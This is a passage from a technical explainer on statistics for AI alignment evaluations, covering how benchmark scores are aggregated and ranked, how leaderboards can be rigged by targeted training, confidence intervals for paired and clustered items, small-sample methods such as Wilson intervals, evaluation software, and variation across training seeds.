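The weights can be equal and the scales identical, and the order can still depend on the formula. Here are two more invented systems, each scored on three dimensions:

| System | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Honesty | Arithmetic mean | Dimensions won | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 95 | 50 | **75.0** | **2** | 72.4 | 50 |
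| Y | 74 | 76 | 72 | 74.0 | 1 | **74.0** | **72** |

The geometric mean is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together. It penalises imbalance, because a one-point gain matters more when the score is low. For X, a point of honesty is worth almost two points of harmlessness. The minimum ignores everything except the weakest dimension. (It is the weakest average, not the worst single response, which is a separate issue when failures are rare but severe.)

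The arithmetic mean lets X's excellent harmlessness make up for its poor honesty. In *Vote'n'Rank*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) question whether high performance on one task should offset low performance on another at all. It arguably can for grammar and sentiment, but this is much less clear for honesty and harmlessness, since a user who gets false medical advice isn't helped by the model's refusal to explain explosives to someone else. The same question arises with Anthropic's Petri, a tool in which one model tests another in simulated conversations and a judge model scores the transcripts on many dimensions, such as deception. Any single figure combining these scores depends on how much good behaviour on one dimension can make up for deception.

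A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, and it can't be used with negative scores. It can also reverse a ranking depending on whether a paper reports successes or failures. X's failure rates are 20, 5 and 50, with a geometric mean of 17.1, and Y's are 26, 24 and 28, with a geometric mean of 25.9. Lower is better for failure rates, so X now wins on the same results. The arithmetic mean gives the same ranking either way, with X ahead by one point.

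On real data, the formula used to combine scores can change which system ranks first, but it doesn't always. Rofin and colleagues re-ranked 30 systems on GLUE and 22 on SuperGLUE, two general language tests, using seven alternatives to the arithmetic mean. All seven gave the same winner as the mean on GLUE, but three gave a different winner on SuperGLUE. The geometric and arithmetic means gave the same top seven systems on both tests, although their full rankings agreed much less.

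Researchers can also choose a formula by checking which one best predicts an outcome they care about. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) rescaled scores on six types of prompt to a common mean and standard deviation, combined them at different quantiles, and checked how well each combination correlated with people's preferences among models trained with those reward models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This approach is good when such an outcome exists, but there is no obvious equivalent for a broad quality like safety.

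### Datasets as voters

If scores on different datasets aren't comparable, it seems natural to ignore the scores and use only the rankings. Each dataset then acts like a voter that ranks the models, and the benchmark needs a voting rule. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply a famous result about elections, Arrow's impossibility theorem, to this situation. With at least three datasets and three models, no rule based only on rankings can meet all of these conditions:

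- No single dataset determines the overall order regardless of the others.
- If every dataset ranks one model above another, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of two models depends only on how the datasets rank those two, and not on any third model.
- The rule works for every possible pattern of rankings.

The third condition is the one that usually fails in practice. A popular rule is the mean win rate, which counts how often a model beats a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen dataset. (This differs from the win rates on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares individual responses.) Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine datasets and three models, here called P, Q and R, which a fourth model S then joins:

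| Number of datasets | Ranking before | Ranking after S joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | P, Q, R | P, Q, S, R |
| 3 | Q, R, P | Q, S, R, P |
| 2 | R, P, Q | R, P, Q, S |

Before S joins, P and Q each have 10 wins over rivals and R has 7. Afterwards Q has 19, P has 16 and R has 9, so Q is alone in first place. (The paper prints 17 for P, but its rankings give 16.) Adding S doesn't change the order of P, Q and R on any dataset. S loses to Q on all nine datasets, so a developer could lift Q to first place by entering a slightly worse version of it.

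Comparing the models two at a time doesn't rank them in this example, because each model loses to one of the others on most of the nine datasets. P beats Q on six, Q beats R on seven, and R beats P on five.

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to the arithmetic mean, because the mean uses the scores themselves, so adding S could not change the order of P and Q on a mean of raw scores. But the mean is sensitive to other changes that shouldn't matter. In the first invented example, suppose the small dataset consists of yes-or-no questions and someone replaces 90% of the answer key with coin flips. The expected scores on that dataset fall from 70 and 60 to 52 and 51. A is still better on it, but B now leads on the dataset mean, by 71.5 to 71.0.

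Zhang and Hardt measured this kind of sensitivity on seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine rankings, covering language and images. They compared it with diversity, which is how much the models' ranking differs from task to task within a benchmark. The more diverse the benchmark, the more its overall ranking could shift after irrelevant changes. A benchmark that repeats one task is perfectly stable but has no diversity. This trade-off is a concern for safety benchmarks, which cover different risks on purpose. The sensitivity measure is a worst case, though, so it shows how far a ranking could move, not how far it usually does.

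### When a consistent ranking exists

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) reply in *Beyond Arrow* that real benchmarks don't produce every possible pattern of rankings, so the fourth condition is too strong. In their study, the voters are metrics within a single dataset, such as accuracy and speed. They describe three structures that each guarantee a consistent majority ranking, though the first two also require an odd number of voters.

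In a single-peaked pattern, the models can be lined up, say from small to large, so that each metric ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. In a group-separable pattern, any set of models can be split into two groups so that each metric ranks all of one group above all of the other. In the third structure, any two metrics disagree on the order of at most one pair of models.

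Metrics can disagree about which model is best and still produce a consistent majority ranking. This happened on one subject of MMLU, a large test of general knowledge. Accuracy, speed and brevity each put a different model first, but GPT-4-0613 beat each of its two rivals on two of the three metrics.

The researchers tested many combinations of models and metrics on MMLU's 57 subjects. The majority ranking was consistent in 93.65% of cases, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. In 46.5% of the combinations, at least one of the three structures held on all 57 subjects.

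The results are less encouraging when broken down by type of metric. The majority ranking was always consistent with three accuracy metrics, which differ only in details such as how much extra text an answer may contain. With one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics, it was consistent 80.84% of the time. Consistency was therefore highest where the metrics measure almost the same thing and the choice of aggregate hardly matters. Helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict, so they are probably more like accuracy and speed, though the MMLU tests don't include them.

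When no consistent ranking exists, Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking whether one model still beats every other. If none does, they suggest reporting a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. This is more honest than naming a single winner when the top models beat one another in a cycle. On OpenML, a collection of machine-learning datasets, 40 of 80 datasets gave a consistent ranking and another 21 had a model that beat all the others. For 18 of the remaining 19, the shortlist was smaller than the full set of models.

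### How many datasets it takes to reach first place

In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculate how many datasets a developer would have to train a model on to put it at the top of a leaderboard. They assume that training on a dataset gives a perfect score on it and changes nothing else, which makes manipulation easier than it would really be.

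| Rule | MMLU: median number of subjects needed (of 57) | BIG-Bench Hard: median number of tasks needed (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 16 | 13 |
| Median | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

On MMLU, a typical model could reach first place on the arithmetic mean by targeting 28% of the subjects. Stronger models need to target fewer. An estimated 14% of models could do it with five subjects or fewer, but this estimate comes from only 22 models and has a 95% interval of 0% to 32%.

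The same calculation shows a larger effect on the HELM Safety scores above, because there are only five datasets and one of them accounts for most of the differences between models. A perfect HarmBench score alone would raise Gemini 2.5 Pro's average from 0.91 to 0.98, level with GPT-5. Nothing suggests that any developer has gamed the average this way. But a developer who worked in good faith on one kind of safety could raise its average just as much, and readers could easily mistake the increase for progress on all five datasets.

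The mean win rate was the hardest rule to manipulate, but S disturbed it in the example above. Stanford's HELM project originally used mean win rates because its tests had different scales. In 2025 it used mean scores for its HELM Capabilities leaderboard, partly because win rates depend on which other models are in the table.

### One number or a profile

Critics of the single average often understate the case for it. People have to choose one model or training method, and five separate scores don't give them an overall ranking. An average with weights fixed in advance also limits cherry-picking. Researchers who report ten dimensions and no aggregate can lead with whichever dimension their method won. Dehghani and colleagues describe a similar problem in fields without standard benchmarks, where researchers can choose tasks that suit their own models.

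An average weights datasets and dimensions by someone else's priorities, and readers can't recover the separate scores from it. If a paper reports a profile, meaning the score on every dataset or dimension, readers can apply their own weights. They can also see where a system is weak, which is often what a developer most needs to know. The system with the highest average may not be the best choice for a particular use. For example, Malik and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can go significantly worse when the reward model comes from a different model family than the model being trained, regardless of the reward model's benchmark score.

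A paper can easily print both the average and the per-dataset scores, and most already have the columns. The per-dataset scores also make it easy to check whether the choice of weights affects the ranking. On HELM Safety, GPT-5 scores at least as high as Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-4 on all five datasets, so no set of weights could put any of those three ahead of it. But GPT-5 scores lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on BBQ (0.97 against 0.99), and lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro on AnthropicRedTeam and XSTest. In both comparisons the order depends on the weights, and a paper that claims a winner should explain why it chose them.

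## How is a confidence interval for an alignment result calculated?

After researchers have decided how to combine and weight their scores, the result still depends on which items happened to be in the test. A confidence interval estimates how much the result would vary with different items. The calculation is short, and errors usually come from treating related items as independent or applying a large-sample formula to a small sample.

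### The standard error of one score

In Miller's framework, where a test's n items are a random draw from a larger pool, let sᵢ be the score on item i, s̄ the mean of the n scores, and μ the unobservable mean over the whole pool. The standard error of s̄ as an estimate of μ is

SE = √[ Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² / (n − 1) / n ]

where Σ means "add up over all the items". When every score is either 0 or 1, this simplifies, apart from a negligible difference between n and n − 1, to

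SE = √[ s̄ × (1 − s̄) / n ]

The standard error for A's 90% on the 200 harmful requests in the invented table is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200) = 0.021, or 2.1 points. The 95% interval is s̄ ± 1.96 × SE, which runs from 85.8% to 94.2%. The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, or bell curve, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre. We can use it here because, by the central limit theorem, the means of large independent samples approximately follow that curve. For B's 87%, the standard error is 2.4 points and the interval runs from 82.3% to 91.7%.

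The shorter formula works only for scores of 0 and 1. If a judge gives partial marks, the formula makes the standard error too large. Miller found this mistake in Meta's report on its Llama 3 models. In an extreme case where a judge gave every response 0.5, the standard error should be zero because the scores don't vary, but the shorter formula would give its highest possible value.

Miller also splits each score into two parts, sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ. Here xᵢ is the average score the model would get if it answered item i endlessly many times, and εᵢ is the luck of this particular answer. The variance of the mean (the square of its standard error) then has two sources:

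Var(s̄) = [ Var(x) + E(σᵢ²) ] / n

Var(x) measures how much the items differ in difficulty, and E(σᵢ²) is the average variance of repeated answers to the same item. The ordinary standard error includes both, even with only one response per item. Averaging K responses per item divides E(σᵢ²) by K but doesn't affect Var(x). In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, two responses per item reduce the total variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of responses can reduce it by more than two thirds. The calculation should use the n item means because responses to the same item aren't independent, so ten responses to each of 200 requests count as 200 observations rather than 2,000.

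Miller advises against reducing the noise by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, unless researchers want to study the model at that low temperature. Lowering it changes the model's behaviour, and in one of his examples this triples the part of the variance that resampling can't remove.

The large pool of requests doesn't actually exist. Researchers wrote the 200 harmful requests, copied them from older datasets or had a model generate them, rather than drawing them at random from all harmful requests. The interval therefore applies at best to other tests built in the same way, and not to kinds of request that the researchers never thought of. It still seems more useful than no interval, since a lead that could vanish with another 200 requests of the same kind is weak evidence for anything broader.

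If the result is meant to apply only to these 200 requests, the confidence interval is narrower. The difficulty of the requests is then fixed, so the only randomness left is in the model's answers, and the variance of the mean is E(σᵢ²)/n. Estimating this variance requires at least two responses per request.

### The difference between two methods

A leads B by three points. If two groups of researchers had tested the models on separate sets of 200 requests, the standard error of the difference would be

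SE(A − B) = √( SE_A² + SE_B² ) = √( 2.12² + 2.38² ) = 3.2 points

and the 95% interval would be 3 ± 6.2, or −3.2 to 9.2 points. But both models answered the same requests, and this formula doesn't take advantage of that.

The paired calculation uses dᵢ, A's score minus B's on each item. It equals 1 if only A's answer is safe, −1 if only B's is safe, and 0 if both or neither are safe. The first formula above then applies, with dᵢ in place of sᵢ.

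Suppose only A is safe on 10 requests and only B on 4, while both are safe on 170 and neither is on 16. These counts add up to the 180 and 174 in the table. The mean difference is 6/200, or 3 points as before, but its standard error is now 1.9 points and the interval runs from −0.65 to 6.65. (Dividing by n instead of n − 1 gives about −0.6 to 6.6.)

Pairing shortens the interval from 12.5 points to 7.3 because some requests are difficult for both models. If the draw happens to include many difficult ones, both scores fall and the difference between them stays about the same. In symbols, the variance of the difference is

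Var(s̄_A − s̄_B) = [ Var(s_A) + Var(s_B) − 2 × Cov(s_A, s_B) ] / n

where the covariance, Cov, is larger when the models tend to succeed on the same items. In the example, the correlation between the two models' item scores is 0.66. Anthropic reports correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for leading models on popular tests. At 0.3, the interval in the example would run from −2.2 to 8.2. Two models trained from the same starting point with slightly different methods are probably more alike than models from different companies, so pairing may help preference-training papers more than most.

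McNemar's test gives a p-value for the same comparison, using only the 14 requests on which the models differ. If the models were equally safe, each of these requests would be as likely to favour A as B. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 4 would then be 0.18, which is the p-value. The lead is therefore compatible with the models being equally safe, as an interval containing zero also implies.

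The two percentages alone aren't enough for this calculation. All of these patterns give 90% for A and 87% for B:

| Requests where only A is safe | Requests where only B is safe | 95% interval for A − B (points) | Exact McNemar p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.6 to 5.4 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 4 | −0.65 to 6.65 | 0.18 |
| 26 | 20 | −3.65 to 9.65 | 0.46 |

In the top row, B fails on every request that A fails on and on six more, and the difference is significant. In the bottom row, the models never fail on the same request. The published table alone doesn't show which case applies, but authors could make this clear by printing the two counts.

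The table also shows why readers shouldn't compare two separate intervals by eye. A's interval (85.8% to 94.2%) overlaps most of B's (82.3% to 91.7%) in all three rows, including the one with a significant difference. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, lists such comparisons as common practice and notes that this "does not answer the question". Requiring that the intervals not overlap is too strict a test even for independent samples. With equal standard errors, separate 95% intervals overlap until the gap between the two scores reaches 3.9 standard errors, but the interval for the difference excludes zero once the gap passes 2.8. If two such intervals don't overlap at all, though, the difference is significant.

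The bolded mean in the invented table needs its own standard error. If the three datasets are independent,

SE(mean) = √( SE₁² + SE₂² + SE₃² ) / 3

The standard errors of A's three scores are 2.1, 2.4 and 3.2 points, so the standard error of its 79.7 average is 1.5 points and the interval runs from 76.7 to 82.7. Half of the variance in that average comes from the smallest dataset, which has 100 harmless requests. A's lead of 1.5 points over B has an unpaired interval of −2.9 to 5.9. A paired interval calculated from item-level scores would probably be narrower, but the lead marked in bold in that table is well within the range of chance.

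### Items that share a source

Suppose a team writes 50 harmful scenarios and has a language model paraphrase each one 20 times. The test then has 1,000 prompts, but a model that fails on one version of a scenario will often fail on the others. These prompts are clustered items, so the formulas above would give intervals that are far too narrow.

The cost depends on the number of items per cluster, m, and on the correlation between scores in the same cluster, ρ. The design effect is the factor by which clustering increases the variance:

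design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

At a within-scenario correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5 times what it would be with independent prompts, so the 1,000 prompts carry about as much information as 95 independent ones. If the model answered 90% of them safely, the naive interval would be 88.1% to 91.9% and the correct one about 84% to 96%. Adding more paraphrases would hardly help, because at this correlation 50 scenarios can never be equivalent to more than 100 independent prompts. A set of 1,000 prompts made from 500 scenarios with two versions each would be equivalent to about 667 independent ones.

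In practice, researchers don't have to know ρ. Miller's clustered standard error uses the scores directly:

SE_clustered² = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The sum covers every pair of different items i and j in the same cluster, counted in both orders. If items in a cluster tend to be above or below average together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out. To compare two models on clustered items, researchers use the same formula with the differences dᵢ.

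Miller tried this on real results for Anthropic models, though on general tests rather than alignment ones. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 for the naive one, so its 9,622 questions give about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones would. The clustered figure was 1.88 times the naive one on MGSM, which translates each mathematics problem into several languages, but only 1.10 times on the reading test RACE-H. The correction varies so much between tests that it's hard to guess in advance.

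Adjusting for clustering can widen an interval even more in behavioural experiments, where researchers often run one prompt many times. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) tests how language models play strategic games, and its repeated trials share a prompt, a game and a history of earlier moves. Its cluster-adjusted intervals are typically 4.1 times as wide as the unadjusted ones for single models and 7.6 times as wide for all models pooled. Widening an interval 4.1 times is equivalent to cutting the sample size by a factor of about 17.

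Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how confidence intervals perform when they ignore the correlation between related problems. The data come from GSM-Symbolic, a mathematics test that generates many variants of each problem from a template, and the correlation within templates was 0.74. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems for one model. When the problems came from 100 templates, the standard deviation of the model's score across draws was 2.7 points. When they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each, it was 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% intervals were about equally wide in both cases, but the share that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

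Questions within a GSM-Symbolic template are unusually uniform. On SWE-bench Verified, where coding tasks come from 12 software projects, the typical correlation within a project was only 0.034. Paraphrases of one harmful scenario are probably closer to the mathematics questions, since only the wording differs, but researchers can easily measure the correlation in their own data.

Researchers must also decide what counts as a cluster. A safety prompt belongs to a scenario, perhaps to a template, and to a category such as fraud or weapons. Qiu's results on MATH-500 suggest that the choice depends on whether the mix of groups varies from draw to draw. Grouping problems by subject and difficulty gave a correlation of 0.40, and intervals adjusted for these groups worked well when the mix varied. When the mix was fixed, unadjusted intervals had 99% coverage, so no adjustment was necessary. By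 the same reasoning, if every version of a safety test would have 40 prompts on fraud and 40 on weapons, the categories aren't clusters, but the scenarios within them still are.

### Small samples and scores near 100%

The ± 1.96 × SE interval, which statisticians call the Wald interval, needs a reasonably large sample. Suppose a model answers 18 of 20 requests safely:

| Method | 95% interval for 18 out of 20 |
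|---|---|
| Normal approximation (Wald) | 76.9% to 103.1% |
| Wilson | 69.9% to 97.2% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 68.3% to 98.8% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely beforehand | 69.6% to 97.0% |

The Wald interval's upper limit of 103% is an impossible safety rate, and its lower limit is also a problem because it's about seven points higher than the other methods give. If the model had answered all 20 safely, the Wald interval would have zero width, which would be most misleading where a single failure could be disastrous.

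Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how well such intervals work. (The CLT is the central limit theorem.) They drew 100 true success rates at random, with every rate between 0 and 100% equally likely. For each rate, they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). They repeated this experiment of 80,000 simulated tests five times with different random seeds. They calculated intervals by each method, at confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%, and measured how often the interval contained the true rate. That fraction is the method's coverage, which should be 95% for a 95% interval.

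At 100 items, the normal-approximation intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time instead of the intended 95%. An exact calculation for the same set-up gives much lower coverage on smaller tests, about 77% with 10 items and 50% with three. In half of the three-item tests, the model gets everything right or everything wrong, so the interval shrinks to a single point.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives for a single success rate. One is the Wilson interval, which is the set of all true rates that would put the observed score within 1.96 standard errors. The Wald method calculates the standard error from the observed score, while Wilson's calculates it separately for each candidate rate, which is why it still works at 0% or 100%. Solving for the limits gives

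[ p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / ( 1 + z²/n )

where p is the observed success rate and z is 1.96. The Clopper–Pearson interval comes from exact binomial probabilities, so its coverage is always at least 95%, but Bowyer and colleagues find it wider than necessary.

They also recommend a Bayesian method, which starts from a prior, a distribution that represents what one believes about the success rate before seeing the data. They use a flat prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After S successes and F failures, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + S, 1 + F), which most statistical software includes. The middle 95% of this distribution is called a credible interval. Given the prior, there's a 95% probability that the true rate is inside it, which is how people often misinterpret confidence intervals. The method also gives the probability that one model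 is better than another. For the first row of the invented table, with flat priors and ignoring the pairing, the probability that A is safer than B is about 82%.

The simulations favour the Bayesian method in one respect, because they draw the true rates from the same distribution that the method uses as its prior, which guarantees the right coverage on average. To address this, Bowyer and colleagues also tried true rates that cluster around 17%, 50% or 83%, along with several fixed rates. With the wrong prior, the Bayesian intervals tended to be too wide in small tests, but this effect faded quickly as the number of items grew. Their coverage generally didn't fall below that of the normal approximation. For a claim about safety, an interval that is slightly too wide is usually safer than one that is too narrow.

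They also simulated more complicated cases. With clustered items, neither the ordinary formula nor Miller's clustered one had the right coverage in small tests. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters did, but they had again generated the data from that model. When two models answered the same items, every non-Bayesian method they tried gave intervals that were too narrow in small tests. The bootstrap also gave intervals that were too narrow for the F1 score, which counts both misses and false alarms and would suit a filter for harmful requests.

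Later work confirms the finding about single success rates. Arawjo simulated 95% intervals on yes-or-no data from a range of distributions:

| Number of items | Wald coverage | Percentile bootstrap coverage | Wilson coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69.1% | 69.4% | 95.6% |
| 30 | 80.3% | 79.7% | 95.9% |
| 50 | 87.5% | 87.8% | 95.2% |
| 80 | 90.1% | 90.4% | 96.0% |
| 100 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 94.6% |

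*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) reports that with fewer than 50 items and high success rates, the coverage of Wald intervals is often below 90% and sometimes as low as 60%. This combination is common in safety testing, where good models score above 90% and an overall score may combine many categories of 20 or 30 prompts each.

Researchers agree less on paired comparisons. Bowyer and colleagues recommend their paired Bayesian method. Arawjo found that an older formula by the statisticians Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage, controlled false positives better and ran much faster. Arawjo also reports that the Bayesian method gets worse beyond about 125 items. Bonett and Price's formula adds one to each of the two counts of disagreement and two to the number of items, then applies the usual paired formula. In the invented example, the counts become 11 and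 5 out of 202, and the interval is −0.9 to 6.8, which leads to the same conclusion about A and B as the Bayesian method.

The number of items needed for the normal approximation depends on the true rate and on how the items relate to one another. Bowyer and colleagues therefore deliberately avoid naming a cutoff, though their title includes "a few hundred". For A's 180 out of 200, the Wilson interval is 85.1% to 93.4%, less than a point away from the Wald interval at each end. Miller's formulas are fine for this many independent items, but the Wilson interval takes no more effort, so there's little reason to use anything else for a single proportion of independent items. Computing time is no reason to avoid the Bayesian methods, since the slowest took about 200 milliseconds.

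### The bootstrap

The bootstrap calculates a confidence interval by simulation instead of a formula. For A's score on the harmful requests, a program draws 200 items with replacement from the 200 in the test, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the score on this new set and repeats the procedure perhaps 10,000 times. The interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the resulting scores.

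The bootstrap adds nothing for a simple mean, and Miller considers it unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the score is complicated. In the table above, its coverage is almost the same as the Wald interval's, so it doesn't solve the problem of small samples. If all 20 answers in a test are safe, every resample is also 100% safe, and the interval has zero width. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* suggests a modified bootstrap that adds a small number of imaginary successes and failures, which kept coverage at or above 95% in its simulations. Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items. For paired yes-or-no data, none of the bootstrap methods in Arawjo's tests reached 95% coverage even with 100 items.

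The bootstrap is more useful for scores with no simple formula, such as a weighted average of sections or a geometric mean. The program then has to resample whatever would be different if someone built the test again:

- For a comparison of two models on the same items, it draws items and keeps both models' scores for each item together.
- For paraphrases, it draws whole scenarios with all their versions.
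- For an average over fixed datasets, it draws items separately within each dataset and recalculates the average each time.

A bootstrap interval can miss the true value far more often than it should if it resamples the wrong thing. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) covers agents that operate a computer, a setting outside alignment in which results depend on the attempt, the configuration of the environment and the app. In its simulations, when the bootstrap resampled only the attempts, just 17% of the 95% intervals contained the true value. Resampling the configurations as well raised this to 56%, still far below 95%. An alignment paper that runs each of 30 scenarios 100 times and resamples the 3,000 transcripts would make the same mistake.

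Resampling whole clusters is unreliable when there are few of them. In Qiu's GSM-Symbolic tests, this version of the bootstrap had coverage of 97% with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with 10. On SWE-bench, coverage was 53% when the 40 tasks came from two projects, and zero when they came from one, because there was nothing to resample. Clustered standard errors also tend to be too small when clusters are few. Data from a single scenario can't show how much scenarios differ, so that has to be estimated from other data. Qiu estimated the correlation on separate data and widened the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage to between 93% and 98% on the concentrated tests, although it worked less well for a score that counted a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded.

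### What current software computes

Inspect is the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) evaluation framework. According to UK AISI's *Standard Scorers*, most of Inspect's built-in scoring functions report the accuracy and its standard error by default. So researchers who use these functions but publish no error bars have usually left out a standard error that Inspect had already calculated.

UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* describes the other options, which are clustered standard errors, a bootstrap standard error from 1,000 resamples, and a confidence interval. The default interval replaces 1.96 with a slightly larger number from Student's t-distribution, which depends on the number of items, or of clusters if the user specifies them. This makes small-sample intervals a little wider but doesn't solve the problem for scores near 100%. For 18 safe answers out of 20, the formula gives 75.6% to 104.4%.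 For small tests with yes-or-no scores, a user would do better to take the counts from Inspect and calculate a Wilson interval.

*Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), a system for running evaluations across many machines, offers Wilson intervals for proportions and two kinds of bootstrap for other scores. Arawjo's package, evalstats, chooses a method based on the type of data and the number of items. It uses Wilson intervals for single success rates and Bonett and Price's intervals for paired ones, and it reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. It calculates the p-value with the mid-p version of McNemar's test, which is less conservative and would give about 0.12 instead of 0.18 in the invented example.

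*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) gives the most complete description of a general-purpose library. The library takes a table with one row per item and model, which is how evaluation software usually saves its results. For one model, it calculates Wilson, Clopper–Pearson or bootstrap intervals. For two models on the same items, it offers McNemar's test, a bootstrap test and a permutation test. The permutation test randomly flips the sign of each item's difference many times and counts how often the average is at least as far from zero as the real one. McNemar's test is exact when the models differ on fewer than 25 items and approximate otherwise. A separate function, cluster_ci, resamples whole clusters.

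Chandrahas checks most of these routines against statsmodels, an established statistics package, or against exact enumeration. The check on the bootstrap intervals is weaker, because it only counts how often they contain the true value in 200 simulated trials. The resulting coverage rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the check could easily miss a shortfall from 95% to 92.5%. The weaker check matters because the library reports a bootstrap interval with every paired comparison, and Arawjo found this kind of interval too narrow for paired yes-or-no data. With fewer than 100 items, the exact McNemar p-value from the same library is safer to report.

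As a demonstration, Chandrahas reanalysed the published MMLU scores of nine models. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after a correction for making 36 comparisons, including the 0.8-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o at the top. All three gaps are more than two standard errors by the unpaired formula, so they would have been significant without the correction. Because the per-item results weren't public, Chandrahas had to use an unpaired test, although all nine models had presumably answered the same 14,042 questions. A paired test would probably have been more sensitive, and some of the three gaps might then have been significant.

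## Would the result hold for other training runs, prompts and models?

A confidence interval over items describes one trained model tested with one prompt wording. In the invented example, the paired interval for A's lead over B on harmful requests (−0.65 to 6.65 points) does not reflect how the lead might change if the researchers trained both models again.

### What more items can and cannot reduce

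Each source of variation needs its own kind of repetition:

| Source of variation | What researchers have to repeat |
|---|---|
| Sampled responses | Generate several responses to each item with the same trained model |
| Training seed | Train again from the same starting model with the same method |
| Prompt wording | Run the same items with other instructions or templates |
| Choice of model | Apply the method to other starting models |

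Adding items averages out the luck in sampled responses, because each item brings a new response, but it doesn't average out the luck in the choice of training run, prompt or model. If a training run happens to go well, the model may do slightly better on every item, so adding items won't remove the advantage. The same is true of a prompt wording that happens to suit one method.

For a gap between two methods, with S training runs per method and n items, a simple version of the arithmetic is

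Var(gap) = σ²_seed / S + σ²_item / n

where σ_seed is the standard deviation of the gap from one pair of training runs to the next, and σ_item is the standard deviation of the paired differences between items. In the invented example, 200 items gave a standard error of 1.9 points. Suppose σ_seed is 2 points:

| Training runs per method | Items | Standard error of the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 2.8 |
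| 1 | 2,000 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 20,000 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 200 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 1.1 |

With one run per method, the standard error can't fall below 2 points, and the researchers can't detect this limit from their own data. With 20,000 items, they would calculate a standard error of 0.19 points, about a tenth of the real one.

### Three training runs of GAPO

Cho and colleagues publish enough detail to calculate an interval over training runs. Their method, GAPO, tests how far a small, deliberately unfavourable change to the model would weaken its preference for the better response in each training pair, and gives less weight to the pairs that weaken most. They trained Mistral-Instruct 7B with GAPO and with SimPO, the rival method, using the same seeds for both. These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0:

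| Training seed | SimPO | GAPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.44 | 33.89 | 3.45 |
| 2 | 30.88 | 34.34 | 3.46 |
| 3 | 33.01 | 35.30 | 2.29 |
| 42 (used in development) | 32.10 | 35.70 | 3.60 |

The gains for seeds 1 to 3 have a mean of 3.07 and a standard deviation of 0.67, so the standard error is 0.67 / √3 = 0.39. The multiplier for three runs is 4.30 rather than 1.96, which gives a 95% interval of 1.4 to 4.7 points. The multiplier is so large because three runs give a poor estimate of the spread. The true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the observed one. Five runs with the same standard deviation would give an interval half as wide.

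This calculation pairs the runs by seed, which is reasonable if a shared seed gives both methods the same order of training examples. The two columns do rise together. Without pairing, the interval is about 0.2 to 5.9, which is still above zero.

The authors were right to keep seed 42 separate. They used it while developing GAPO, so its result may partly reflect choices that happened to work well in that run. Including it would narrow the interval to between 2.2 and 4.2, but the extra precision would come from the least independent of the four runs. The paper's main table nevertheless uses the scores from seed 42, which has the highest GAPO win rate and the largest gain over SimPO of the four.

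All the runs were also tested on the same 805 prompts. The interval of 1.4 to 4.7 therefore covers new training runs on the same prompts, whereas an interval over items covers new prompts with the same runs. The paper gives no standard error over prompts for the gain, but 1.5 points is plausible, since Guo and colleagues report 1 to 2 points for scores on such benchmarks. With that figure, the combined standard error would be about 1.55, and the interval would run from roughly zero to 6.

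A known seed spread is also useful for checking results that rest on a single run. Here are three from the same paper:

- The bolded 27.8 against a rival's 27.4 comes from training with 20% of the labels flipped. GAPO's standard deviation over seeds was 0.72 on clean data, so a gap that small between two single runs could easily go the other way.
- As evidence that GAPO needs less training data, the authors note that it reached 33.0 after three quarters of an epoch (one pass through the data), while SimPO had 32.1 after a full one. But with seed 3, SimPO reached 33.01 with its usual training.
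- Four sizes of the unfavourable change gave raw win rates between 37.0 and 38.7. The best two differ by 0.8 points, and two runs with identical settings would typically differ by almost as much.

### Seeds for only one of the methods

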